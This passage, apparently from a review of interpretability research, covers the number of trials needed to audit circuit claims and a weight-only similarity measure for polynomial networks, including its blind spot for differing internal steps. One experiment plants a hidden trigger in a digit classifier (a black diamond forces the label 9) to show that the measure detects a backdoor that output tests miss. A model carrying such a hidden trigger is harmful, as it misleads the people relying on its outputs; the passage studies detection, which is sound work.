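interventions. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, that is about 300. If two mechanisms give the same outputs and the experimenter observes only outputs, D* is zero and no number of trials is enough. For claims about circuit size, D* shrinks with the square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold, so halving the gap quadruples the cost. In tests on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the researchers established 220 of the 223 claims they audited.

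Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare models using only their weights. Their method requires networks built from sums and products, without units such as ReLUs, so that each network is a polynomial. They compute a similarity between the two polynomials over all possible inputs, which equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. In one experiment, they trained a network to label any picture of a digit as 9 if it contained a small black diamond. Comparing outputs on ordinary pictures missed this change, but comparing the polynomials detected it.

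This similarity measure avoids the problem of choosing test inputs, but it compares only the functions, not the steps that compute them. One network might multiply x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂ in a single hidden unit, while another squares x₁ and x₂ in separate units and subtracts the results. Both compute x₁² − x₂², so their similarity is exactly 1, but deleting one hidden unit makes the first network output zero and leaves the second with x₁² or −x₂².
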